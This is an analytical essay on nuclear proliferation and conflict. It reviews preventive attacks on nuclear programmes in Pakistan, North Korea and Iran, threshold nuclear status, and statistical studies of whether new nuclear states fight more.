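Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta was further along when India considered bombing it. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi considered a joint raid with Israel in 1982 and 1984, and Fuhrmann reports that she approved a plan before calling it off at the last minute. Her son and successor, Rajiv, took up the idea again in 1986 and 1987. Indian officials feared that other countries would condemn them. Pakistani officials considered attacking Indian nuclear installations in 1984. Fuhrmann thinks war would have been possible, perhaps likely, if Indira Gandhi had gone ahead.

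In 1988 India and Pakistan agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the sites every January since 1992. Neither country gave up its nuclear programme. The agreement dealt with only part of the commitment problem, but each country could enforce that part because it could retaliate against the other's sites.

The 1994 crisis over North Korea began when the IAEA found irregularities in the country's nuclear accounts and asked for special inspections. North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, then the American defence secretary, later said that Washington had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". The risk was large because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and Fuhrmann cites the military consequences as one reason the United States held back. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October,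 North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 amid American accusations of secret enrichment, and North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006.

The Agreed Framework therefore gave about eight years without a war, though it did not stop the number of nuclear-armed states from growing. The decision not to attack Kahuta had longer-lasting effects. The Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had built up the plant, later sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A successful raid might have prevented some of those sales, but it might also have started a war and delayed Pakistan's programme by only a few years.

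### India and Pakistan after the 1998 tests

India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests on 28 and 30 May. Within a year they were at war, after Pakistani soldiers occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India lost more than 500 soldiers retaking the posts but ordered its air force not to cross the line. Pakistan withdrew in July 1999 under American pressure.

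The Kargil war offers evidence for both Waltz and Sagan. Waltz would expect India's restraint and the war's limited scale. But a few Pakistani generals planned the operation, apparently believing that nuclear weapons would stop India from widening the war, and Pakistan's prime minister later denied that they had told him what they were doing. This fits both Sagan's worry about armies and the stability–instability paradox.

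In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan and moved about half a million troops to the border. The two armies faced each other there for ten months, but India did not attack.

Later crises were less frequent, but India used force across a wider area. After gunmen killed 166 people in Mumbai in 2008, India did not strike. In 2016 it said it had sent soldiers on short raids across the Line of Control in Kashmir. In 2019 its aircraft bombed a site in Pakistan proper for the first time since 1971, and Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter the next day. The most extensive fighting came in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir in April. India responded with missiles and air strikes, including strikes in Pakistan's most populous province. Both sides then attacked each other's air bases before agreeing to a ceasefire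 on 10 May, the fourth day.

| Period | Major crises | Crises per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 to 1997 | 1984, 1986–87, 1990 | 0.21 |
| May 1998 to 2002 | 1999, 2001–02 | 0.43 |
| 2003 to 2025 | 2008, 2016, 2019, 2025 | 0.17 |

The rate just after the tests is about double the rates in the earlier and later periods, but it depends on only two events. If guards had stopped the gunmen outside parliament in 2001, the rate would probably have been no higher than in the other periods. The tests are also a doubtful starting point, because both countries could already have assembled weapons within hours or days, according to the Carnegie Endowment study *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* (Levite and Dalton, 2026).

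The danger continued after the arsenals had matured. By 2025 both countries had well over a hundred warheads, so neither could hope to destroy the other's arsenal. In each new crisis, the question was how far conventional attacks could go before one of them considered using nuclear weapons.

### North Korea since 2006

North Korea tested nuclear weapons six times between 2006 and 2017. Its deadliest clashes with the South in those years came in 2010. An international investigation found that a North Korean torpedo had sunk a South Korean warship that March, killing 46 sailors, although North Korea denied it. In November North Korean artillery killed four people on a South Korean island. In 2017, after North Korea tested missiles that might reach American cities, President Donald Trump threatened it with "fire and fury". He met its leader, Kim Jong Un, the following year.

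North Korea's earlier violence makes these events weaker evidence that the bomb emboldened it. Its commandos tried to kill South Korea's president in 1968, its agents blew up a South Korean airliner in 1987, and the two navies fought in 1999 and 2002. Nobody has attacked North Korea since 2006, but this is also weaker evidence for nuclear deterrence because the artillery near Seoul had already helped to deter an attack in 1994.

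### Threshold status as a lasting condition

Levite and Dalton argue that a state can choose to stay at the nuclear threshold, which most research treats as a brief stage on the way to a bomb. They define a threshold state as one that could make at least one nuclear device within about three to six months of deciding to. Such a state needs weapons-grade material or the means to make it quickly, a warhead design, a way to deliver the warhead, military plans for handling it, and a policy of holding back for now. A state that has made the core and other components and only has to assemble them is already past the threshold.

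Intention separates a threshold state from one that merely has advanced nuclear technology. Japan could probably build a weapon within months, and has been able to do much of the necessary work since the 1970s, but Levite and Dalton see little evidence of a plan to build one. India reached the threshold before its 1974 test and probably stayed there until the late 1980s or early 1990s. If a transition runs from reaching the threshold to having usable weapons, India's lasted well over a decade, and Japan may never start one.

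Staying at the threshold of a nuclear weapon has advantages for a government. It can promise its own hawks that the option is open and assure foreigners that it is not building a bomb. It can demand concessions for stopping, or threaten to build a weapon if anyone attacks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids members to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons but does not define those words, so a state can make much progress towards a weapon without clearly breaking the treaty. IAEA inspectors normally check only nuclear material and have no routine authority to look for warhead designs or missile work.

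Staying at the threshold has these attractions, but it also exposes a state to attack for longer. In another example with invented numbers, a threshold state faces a 5% chance of attack each year, so its chance of being attacked at least once in ten years is about 40%. A state that dashes for a bomb faces a 15% chance in each of two years, for a total risk of about 28%. A long stay at the threshold therefore turns much of the danger of a transition into a state risk.

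### Iran up to June 2025

Under a 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran limited its uranium to 3.67% U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April.

Weapons use uranium enriched to about 90%, and 60% is much closer to that than it sounds. About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are U-235, and enrichment raises that share by removing other atoms. Starting with a thousand atoms and losing no U-235, reaching 3.67% means removing about 810 atoms, reaching 60% means removing about 180 more, and reaching 90% means removing only four more.

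By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, containing about 265 kg of U-235. The IAEA treats 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon, so Iran had enough for about ten if it enriched the stock further. No other state without nuclear weapons was enriching uranium to 60%, a level with no plausible civilian purpose.

Iranian officials publicised how far the programme had advanced. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of the country's atomic energy organisation, compared it to a car for which Iran had made the engine and the gearbox. That May, Dalton and Levite (2024) observed in *Iran's Nuclear Threshold Challenge* that officials were already speaking as if Iran had reached the threshold. It is less certain that Iran could have built a warhead in three to six months, because much less is public about its work on weapons than about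 its uranium. American intelligence agencies said in March 2025 that Iran was not building a bomb.

### The strikes of 2025 and the war of 2026

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its inspection obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The United States struck the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan on 22 June, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. The Iranian government counted more than a thousand people killed in Iran over the twelve days.

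President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. An early American intelligence assessment, leaked to the press, estimated that they had delayed it by a few months, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of up to two years. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes every enrichment plant as destroyed or badly damaged except one at Isfahan, whose condition is unknown. Iran had declared that plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material.

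Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), which the Iranian news site presents as the text of the IAEA's latest report, covers the main events of the following months. The agency withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with it. The two sides agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, after the IAEA's board passed another resolution criticising Iran. On 29 January 2026 the agency warned that without information and access it would not be able to rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material.

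The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, in a broader war that included strikes on nuclear sites. Trump has insisted that the war was meant to prevent an Iranian bomb. Intense fighting wound down in April, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, but talks on limiting the nuclear programme never got going.

Israel and the United States went back to war with Iran eight months after the June 2025 strikes, so those strikes did not settle the future as a victory does in the two-period model. Fuhrmann had warned long before 2025 that Iran had many more nuclear sites than Iraq or Syria, which made a successful attack less likely. He also mentioned American fears that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's oil. The 2026 war disrupted shipping there, and reopening the strait is now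 part of any proposed settlement.

The attacks also left inspectors knowing less about Iran's uranium. Before June 2025 IAEA inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day. In November 2026 the agency could not say where the 440.9 kg was, or what had become of another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. Both figures describe the stock before the first strikes. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, spoke in June of a "widespread impression" that the stock was still near Isfahan. A government deciding whether to attack a third time would therefore know less than Israel did in June 2025, though none of this is evidence that Iran is building a weapon.

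Iran has little reason to let IAEA inspectors return quickly. Both rounds of attack followed adverse IAEA findings, and Tehran accuses the United States and Israel of using the agency's authority as cover. *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, insists the IAEA must condemn the bombing before it can demand inspections.

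The deadlock continued in early December 2026. Inspectors had recently visited the Bushehr power station but no other Iranian nuclear facility. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September, the first such referral in twenty years. Iran replied on 2 December that the Council no longer had any basis for acting because, in Iran's view, the resolution behind the 2015 agreement had expired (Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*, 2026). Trump suggested in November that the United States did not need a deal. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was more hopeful, and in Khaleej Times' *UN chief calls US February attack on Iran 'miscalculation', says deal possible* (2026) he outlines a trade of limited enrichment for free navigation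 through the Strait of Hormuz.

As far as outsiders know, Iran has not acquired nuclear weapons, so a list of nuclear-armed states shows no change between 2021 and 2026. Such a list leaves out two wars that the United States and Israel fought largely over the possibility that Iran would acquire them.

### The debate in Tehran

Iran's official position is that it does not want nuclear weapons, and Ali Khamenei, supreme leader at the time of the first strikes, had issued a religious ruling against them. Officials began to qualify that position before anyone bombed the programme. Tabnak's *Has There Been a Change in Iran’s Nuclear Doctrine* (2024) quotes Kamal Kharrazi, an adviser to Khamenei, as saying that Iran would have to change its doctrine if its existence were in danger. The commander responsible for protecting nuclear sites said in April 2024 that a threatened Israeli attack on them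 could also lead Iran to change its doctrine.

Levite and Dalton call this use of the threshold "dissuasion". It failed to stop Israel from attacking Iran. Iran then did not visibly carry out its threat. It may have been bluffing, the strikes may have left it unable to build a bomb quickly, or it may have feared another attack.

*From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, reports that in October 2025 Ali Shamkhani, a former defence minister, said on television that he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s. By November 2026 the debate had moved well beyond former officials. Tabnak's *بحث درباره تغییر دکترین هستهای ایران به بالاترین سطوح حاکمیت رسیده است* ("debate over changing Iran's nuclear doctrine has reached the highest levels of government"), an article from a European think tank, discusses whether stopping at the threshold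 still makes sense after repeated wars, and whether leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty could be the first step away from that policy.

Such talk is hard to interpret. Conflicts Forum's *Sitrep*, a collection of commentary largely sympathetic to Tehran, also describes a shifting consensus on nuclear doctrine, but people who want Washington to lift its naval blockade have a reason to make an Iranian bomb sound close. As of July, according to Levite and Dalton, officials still claimed to want to keep what they had and go no further. Leaving the treaty would itself be dangerous, because a member must give three months' notice, and Israel and the United States would then know how long they had to act.

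### Whether the war encourages others

Iran stopped short of building a bomb and has been attacked twice, while North Korea built one and has not been attacked. Levite and Dalton think that Iran's leaders could reasonably conclude that a bomb would protect them, especially if they also remember Iraq, Libya and Ukraine, which gave up nuclear weapons or programmes and later faced invasion or foreign intervention. Chatham House's *The Iran war risks triggering a new wave of nuclear proliferation* (2026) warns that other states may now want their own deterrent, and notes growing public support for national nuclear capabilities in Turkey, Poland and South Korea.

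Much of the evidence has other explanations, however. Chatham House acknowledges that the strains on the treaty began before the war. Poland's president has called for a security strategy "based on nuclear potential", many South Korean politicians want the capacity to build a weapon, and in June 2026 Finland's parliament removed a blanket ban on nuclear weapons from its law. Levite and Dalton connect this interest mainly to allies' doubts about American protection. The war may have deepened those doubts, for instance through the reported transfer of American missile defences from South Korea to the Middle East. But nobody in Warsaw or Seoul expects the United States to bomb their country. None of the three examples is a decision to build a weapon.

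States that do have reason to fear an attack could draw different lessons from the precedents. Iraq worked harder on a bomb after the 1981 attack, while Syria did not rebuild after the one in 2007. Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, although it had been seeking better relations with the West for years. Iran's experience could deter other states as easily as encourage them, since its nuclear programme brought it years of sanctions and two wars without producing a weapon. No new programme is known to have started since the second war began, but that is also poor evidence of how states will respond, because less than a year has passed and such programmes usually start in secret and take years.

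A government that still wanted a bomb after watching Iran might conclude that it should avoid the threshold, or at least hide that it had reached it. It would declare fewer sites, cooperate less with inspectors and not boast about its ability to build a bomb. Other states would have to guess more often about nuclear programmes, and one might again attack a country that has none.

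## Statistical studies of new nuclear states and of concentrated power

To avoid relying on a few famous crises, political scientists have studied every state, or every pair of states, over several decades and compared how often those with and without nuclear weapons fought. Most use a public dataset of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. These disputes range from a warship in contested waters to a world war, and most kill nobody. The usual unit of observation is the pair-year, so India and Pakistan in 1987 are one observation and the same pair in 1988 is another.

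### States on the way to a bomb

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every known case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They counted an attack as seriously considered if a leader or cabinet-level official authorised it, asked another country to help with it, or argued for it in private. Their cases therefore include some little-known plans. According to Fuhrmann, Egypt planned to destroy Israel's Dimona reactor in 1967, and the Soviet Union asked for American help in attacking a South African plant in the 1970s.

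The main comparison is between pairs of states that had fought each other and pairs that had not. The coefficient for violent conflict is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8. The data show that past fighting makes an attack more likely, but not precisely how much more. Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same number, which confirms the arithmetic but not the choice of variables. Dictatorships were also more likely to be targeted than democracies, and every state without nuclear weapons whose facilities were attacked was undemocratic.

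Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. This is hard to reconcile with the reasons officials gave for not bombing China, North Korea or Pakistan. One possible explanation is that when researchers count attacks and plans together, a government that considers an attack but drops it because of the likely consequences is still a positive case. There are also so few cases that failing to find an effect is only weak evidence that none exists.

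A more serious weakness is that most of the attacks came during wars that were already under way. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps counted only two peacetime strikes, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria. Air forces at war bomb many kinds of targets, and Iraq hit Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr several times in the 1980s as part of a campaign against Iranian industry. Some of the link between fighting and attacks on nuclear sites therefore reflects wartime bombing in general.

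In the same article, Fuhrmann and Kreps judged an attack on Iran less likely than the press suggested, because neither Israel nor the United States had fought a direct war with it. Israel attacked thirteen years later, after it and Iran had exchanged air and missile strikes in 2024. The attack therefore followed the kind of violent history that Fuhrmann and Kreps thought was usually necessary.

Sobek, Foster and Robison's *Conventional Wisdom?* (2012) covers armed attacks of every kind from 1945 to 2001. It finds that the closer a state gets to a nuclear weapon, the more likely it is to be attacked, especially over territory. Once the state has the weapon, the risk drops sharply, though not below the risk for states that never sought one. Bas and Coe's model predicts the rise before acquisition. The drop afterwards partly supports Waltz, but he would expect a nuclear state to be safer than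 one without the bomb, and this evidence suggests it is at best equally safe.

The main problem with this result is that governments choose when to seek the bomb. They hurry when they feel most threatened, and the worst threats usually ease with time. Attacks would then increase before acquisition and decrease after it even if the weapon had no effect. Researchers must also judge how close each state was to having a bomb in each year. Levite and Dalton describe how intelligence services have to determine the status of every component and the government's intentions, and they cite Iraq as a case in which American intelligence failed. Rivals acted on what they believed at the time, even if researchers now know more.

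Scholars who classified states as nuclear, nuclearising or non-nuclear from 1950 to 2000 reached a similar result. Starting a weapons programme made a state a likely target of preventive attack, particularly by states that already had the bomb and stood to lose most from its spread. But most of those nuclear states were great powers, which for many reasons use force in more places than other states do. This makes it hard to tell from the comparison whether they acted to protect their nuclear advantage or simply as great powers usually do.

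In *Nuclear weapons as shields*, Beardsley and Asal (2009) studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000. They found that states with weapons programmes were more prone to crises, whereas having the weapon made little difference to how often crises occurred, but opponents of nuclear states were more reluctant to turn to violence. They adjusted for two ways in which states in crises might differ from other states, but some crises involving states with weapons programmes were about the programme itself, and others led the state to start it.

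Some scholars find that threshold states, which are able to build a nuclear weapon, start more conflicts, while others find no relationship. *When personalism matters* (2024) attributes this disagreement to earlier work overlooking how far a single ruler dominates each government. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* takes a middle position, arguing that the ability to build a bomb can make a state safer under some conditions and cause instability under others. Part of the disagreement may come from definitions. If a state counts as latent because it has enrichment or reprocessing plants, Japan and Iran belong in the same group, even though Japan's plants, unlike Iran's, have not been bombed.

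### Whether experience calms new nuclear states

Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, compared militarised disputes by how long the states involved had had nuclear weapons. He examined whether the challenged state reciprocated, meaning that it responded with a threat or force of its own. New nuclear states were significantly more likely to reciprocate when challenged, and the states they challenged were also more likely to reciprocate. Both effects reversed as states had the weapons for longer.

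Learning could produce this pattern. The leader of a new nuclear state doesn't know what the weapon can achieve and may expect too much of it. Suppose he judges challenges backed by the bomb as if he had seen four out of five succeed, and will make one only if he puts the chance of success above 60%. If his first challenge fails, his estimate falls from 80% to four in six, or 67%, and he tries again. A second failure lowers it to four in seven, or 57%, and he stops. His opponents are learning too. At first they cannot tell which of his threats are serious, so they may stand firm to find out. Later both sides have a better idea of what the other will fight over, and they let more challenges pass. Khrushchev's deadlines over Berlin and his missiles in Cuba, followed by a calmer decade, are the obvious example.

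If learning is the cause, the number of crises a government has lived through should matter more than the number of years since its first test. A state that avoids crises for twenty years learns little from its own experience, although it may learn from watching others. A new leader may also have to learn again. These predictions separate learning from other changes over time. For example, an older arsenal is usually larger and harder to destroy, so its owner has less reason to fear a surprise attack. The groups being compared also contain different states. Britain and France weigh heavily in the group with fifty years of experience and Pakistan in the group with five, and their disputes were different before any of them had nuclear weapons.

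The reciprocation rate is also an odd measure of danger. If one state makes ten challenges in a decade and opponents answer four, while another makes four and opponents answer three, the second has the higher rate (75% against 40%) but fewer confrontations. An unanswered challenge may be trivial, or it may mean that the other side has given in.

Some scholars accept that new nuclear states tend towards conventional aggression and become less aggressive with experience, but argue that this is the only important way proliferation has caused conflict. In their view, the few attacks on nuclear sites would have happened without a nuclear programme and did not lead to wider fighting. Like Waltz, they doubt that a rival could be sure of destroying a small arsenal. They also argue that the most dangerous accidents happen during crises, which leaders bring on by trying to change the status quo soon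 after they get the bomb. If so, most of the danger of an accident would also fall in the early years. This argument dates from 2016, and the point about wider fighting has not held up, because the United States and Israel fought a second, larger war with Iran within a year of bombing its nuclear sites.

The long-run records of individual pairs of states only partly fit the learning explanation. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith 2021) describes low conflict between China and the Soviet Union from 1949 to 1964, when only the Soviet Union had the bomb. Conflict rose substantially once China had it too, then subsided after about two decades. Horowitz would expect this pattern, although the two governments had begun to quarrel several years before the Chinese test. Conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union rose after 1945, with no clear further jump after the Soviet test in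 1949.

### Pairs in which both sides have the bomb

Robert Rauchhaus (2009) compared all pairs of states and concluded that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than two states without nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reanalysed his data and found no significant difference in the chance of war or of conflict at lower levels of violence. In an earlier account of the work, Bell and Miller (2013) attribute the original figure to a computational error that exaggerated the deterrent effect by a factor of several million.

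The corrected result is consistent with a fairly large effect in either direction. Bell and Miller accept that nuclear weapons may deter certain kinds of war, such as wars of conquest. But they argue that pairs like Britain and China have plenty of other reasons not to fight, because the two countries are far apart and a conventional war between great powers would already be ruinous. Their result for low-level conflict depends on accounting for how much each pair fought before both sides had the bomb.

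Bailo and Goldsmith object to the comparison itself. They give each pair a yearly conflict score, which is zero if there is no dispute and rises with hostility and deaths. The averages for 1954 to 2010 are:

| Who has nuclear weapons | Pairs | Pair-years | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One side | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both sides | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

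Pairs of nuclear states appear twenty-five times as prone to conflict as pairs without nuclear weapons, but most of the non-nuclear pairs are like Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about and no means of reaching each other. The nuclear pairs are also varied. Of the 44 pairs, 25 had no conflict at all, while five account for more than four-fifths of the group's total conflict score. India and Pakistan alone account for about a quarter of the total.

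Bailo and Goldsmith therefore studied three pairs of states with a method called synthetic control. For each, they built an artificial pair from a weighted mix of other pairs in which at most one side had the bomb. A computer program chose the weights so that, for the period before both sides of the real pair had nuclear weapons, the mix matched that pair as closely as possible on past conflict and twenty-one other characteristics, such as distance, trade and military strength. The mix's later record is an estimate of what would have happened if the second state had not acquired the bomb.

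| Pair | Both nuclear from | Largest weights in the mixture | Conflict afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 1990 | Egypt–Israel 57%, Greece–Turkey 32% | Clearly above the estimate |
| China and India | 1988 | Nicaragua–Costa Rica 53%, Greece–Turkey 35% | Close to the estimate, near zero |
| North Korea and United States | 2006 | Israel–Saudi Arabia 35%, Greece–Turkey 29% | Below the estimate |

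Only India and Pakistan fought more than the method predicts. Writers on the subject have also discussed this pair the most, and Bailo and Goldsmith suspect that the stability–instability paradox is popular because of this one case. A refined version of the theory predicts more conflict only where the weaker side cares more about the dispute. That fits Pakistan, but it should also have fit North Korea, where Bailo and Goldsmith found no increase.

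The method has its own weaknesses. More than half of the artificial India–Pakistan pair consists of Egypt and Israel, which signed a peace treaty in 1979. Their peace has nothing to do with Pakistan's bomb, so the artificial pair may be too calm after 1990, which would make the gap between it and the real pair too large. An uprising in Indian-administered Kashmir had also begun by 1990 and would have raised tension even without the bomb. All wars with at least 1,000 deaths get the same fatality score, and Bailo and Goldsmith average the scores over five years. As a result, the period around the Kargil war scores higher than the wars of 1965 and 1971, which killed many more people. The North Korea data cover only four years after 2006.

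Trager reports a very different result in his working paper on nuclear stability. When a pair moves from an unstable nuclear balance to a stable one, it becomes 950% more likely to have a militarised dispute, so a 2% chance in a given year would rise to 21%. This need not contradict Bell and Miller, since they compare nuclear pairs with non-nuclear ones, while Trager compares stable with unstable nuclear balances. He finds no evidence that pairs heading for more disputes were more likely to choose stable balances. However, few pairs have made this change, so a handful of rivalries could strongly influence the estimate. If the estimate is right, small disputes become more common as the danger of a first strike recedes.

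Much of the violence between nuclear powers does not appear in datasets of direct clashes. In the 1980s, for example, Afghan fighters shot down Soviet aircraft with American missiles, but no American unit fired on a Soviet one. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan 2026) measures such indirect conflict and finds that pairs of nuclear states are significantly more likely to engage in it. Atwell and Logan argue that earlier studies had mixed results because they left it out. But the United States and the Soviet Union had interests around the world and took sides in many foreign wars, and they might have done so without nuclear weapons. The finding also covers any two nuclear states, however long they have had the weapons, so it is more relevant to the lasting effect of more states having them than to the danger of the transition to having them.

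Most of these datasets end before the wars of the 2020s. In *Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling*, Park (2026) examines three conflicts of 2025, between Israel and Iran, India and Pakistan, and Russia and Ukraine, and sees in them a lower threshold for conventional war. These three cases alone cannot show whether such conflicts have become more frequent, because that would also require counting the pairs of states that did not fight in those years.

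### Wars between nuclear and non-nuclear states

A one-sided nuclear advantage has not reliably kept the peace. Avey counts sixteen wars from 1945 to 2010 between states with nuclear weapons and states without them, compared with nineteen in which neither side had them. The sixteen run from Korea in 1950 to Iraq in 2003 and include Argentina's war with Britain over the Falkland Islands and two wars between China and Vietnam.

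The two totals are close, but there were about ten times as many non-nuclear pairs. Bailo and Goldsmith's pair-years give a rough rate of 3 wars per 10,000 pair-years where one side had the bomb and 0.4 where neither did. Having the bomb when an opponent doesn't is therefore no guarantee of peace, though the bomb did not necessarily cause these wars, since nuclear states are mostly powerful states that fight far from home.

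Avey explains the pattern by the weakness of the non-nuclear side. A weak state poses so little danger that the political damage from a nuclear strike against it would outweigh the gains, and the weak state knows this. A strong non-nuclear state has to be much more careful because it could threaten its opponent's survival. Most of the wars on his list fit this explanation, since the nuclear side was usually far stronger in conventional forces too. He also checks whether strong non-nuclear states avoid war because they get their way without it, but finds no sign of this. He warns that the outbreak of war does not prove that nuclear weapons had no influence. In 1973, Egypt's leaders planned a limited attack because they took Israel's nuclear weapons seriously.

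The count depends on several decisions. Avey treats a war fought by an American-led coalition as a contest between the United States and its opponent, leaving out the smaller members. Another list of wars includes the Soviet Union as a participant in the Korean War, which removes that war from this group. None of the sixteen wars took place between 1945 and 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, so the list is evidence about pairs of states in which only one has nuclear weapons, not about a world with a single nuclear state.

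Comparing Avey's list with the dates when states acquired the bomb gives a rough test of whether new nuclear states fight more. By 2010, ten states had acquired the bomb and had held it for a combined total of about 400 years. About 50 of those years fell within five years of a state's acquiring it. If wars were equally likely at any time, about two of the sixteen on the list should fall in those early years. Four do: the Korean War, which began just under five years after the first US test; the Sinai war of 1956, in which Britain took part; and Israel's wars of 1967 and 1969. Chance alone would produce four or more about one time in eight. The result also changes if Israel had no usable weapon until after the war of June 1967.

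Bell and Miller find that pairs of states in which only one has nuclear weapons have more low-level conflict than other pairs, though not more wars. They think this is because a new nuclear state acquires wider interests and gets into disputes with countries it had not fought before. They see little sign that it relies on the bomb for protection while attacking stronger opponents. In 2013, they inferred that a nuclear Iran would be more likely to quarrel with new adversaries around the Gulf than to attack Israel or old enemies such as Iraq.

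Nuclear states do not seem able to dictate to non-nuclear ones. About 90% of the disputes Avey examines between nuclear and non-nuclear states ended in a draw. Among those that never became wars, the nuclear side won 41 and the other side 20. Fuhrmann cites research on more than 200 military threats made from 1918 to 2001 to force another state to change its behaviour. Nuclear states succeeded no more often than others. Matthew Kroenig, however, finds that the side with the larger nuclear arsenal tends to win crises. Much of this disagreement is about which confrontations to count and what counts as winning. None of these results suggests that a small new arsenal lets its owner dominate a region.

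### Concentrated power before and after 1945

Researchers studied the effects of concentrated power before there were enough nuclear states to compare. In *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965* (1972), J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey calculated each major power's share of the group's total capabilities from its population, industry and armed forces. They then measured how concentrated the shares were and how much they changed over time.

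For *n* powers with shares *s*, concentration is the square root of (Σ*s*² − 1/*n*)/(1 − 1/*n*). It is 0 when all the shares are equal and 1 when one power has everything. If one of five powers has 60% and the other four have 10% each, the sum of the squares is 0.40 and concentration is 0.5. If the leader then falls to 10% while another power rises to 60%, concentration is still 0.5. Half of all the capabilities have changed hands, but this shows up only in the separate measure of movement.

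Singer and colleagues found that greater concentration of capabilities went with more war among major powers in the nineteenth century and less in the twentieth. They used five-year periods, which gives only 29 observations, or about 15 per century, and the two world wars dominate the twentieth-century observations. A relationship that reverses in 1900 is a poor basis for predictions about a different century with a different technology.

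Edward Mansfield later reported that wars among the major powers were most frequent when power was moderately concentrated. This would explain how researchers could link greater concentration to more war in one period and less war in another, if concentration was mostly below that moderate level in the first period and above it in the second. It would also mean that a shift between concentrated and dispersed power, in either direction, passes through the most dangerous range. But the concentration of general power differs from the number of states with a particular weapon. The index does not count nuclear weapons, so the Soviet Union's score did not jump when it tested a bomb in 1949.

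A. F. K. Organski proposed *power transition theory* in his 1958 textbook *World Politics*. He held that war is most likely when power is evenly divided between a leading state and a dissatisfied challenger that is catching up. A satisfied challenger has little reason to fight, which is the usual explanation for why the United States overtook Britain peacefully. Organski expected the challenger to start the war, usually while it was still weaker, whereas the models of preventive war predict that the declining leader attacks. Evidence that wars cluster around parity would therefore not show which explanation is right.

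Graham Allison popularized a similar idea in *Destined for War* (2017), which lists sixteen cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war. Even if the sixteen were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for this 75% rate would be about 48% to 93%, and they are not random, since Allison had to decide which rivalries qualified. He also gives no comparison rate for great powers whose relative strength was steady, and European great powers fought one another very often in those centuries. Two of the four peaceful cases, the Cold War and Germany's rise within Europe after 1990, occurred after 1945.

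Power transition theory has other critics. Richard Ned Lebow and Benjamin Valentino object that its supporters have seldom used historical cases to show that leaders went to war for the reasons the theory gives. Xinru Ma and David Kang point out that nearly all the cases come from Europe after the 1820s, and argue that scholars who rely on this narrow record expect transitions to cause war more often than they do. Michael Beckley thinks the danger can come when a rising state realises that it will not catch up, and he gives Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 as an example. If he is right, a list of completed transitions could leave out some of the wars that expected shifts in power help to cause.

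### Ten entrants and no nuclear war

Ten states have acquired nuclear weapons, too few for a statistical study to detect even a large effect reliably. Suppose a settled nuclear state has a 20% chance of a grave crisis in any five-year period and a new one has a 40% chance. On average, four of ten new states would have a grave crisis, compared with two of ten settled ones. But four or more would have one about 12% of the time even if new states were no more dangerous than settled ones. At the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need to see grave crises in at least five of the ten, and would therefore miss a real doubling of the risk almost two times in three.

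Studies of pairs of states have far more observations, but many of these are not independent. The 1,115 pair-years in Bailo and Goldsmith's table in which both states had nuclear weapons come from 44 pairs of the same few states. When the Soviet Union broke up, for example, all of Moscow's relationships changed at once. If these pairs had fought at the same rate as pairs with one nuclear state, we would expect about one-third of a war over those 1,115 pair-years. There was one war, at Kargil. Neither zero nor one would have been surprising, which is why Bell and Miller could find no significant difference.

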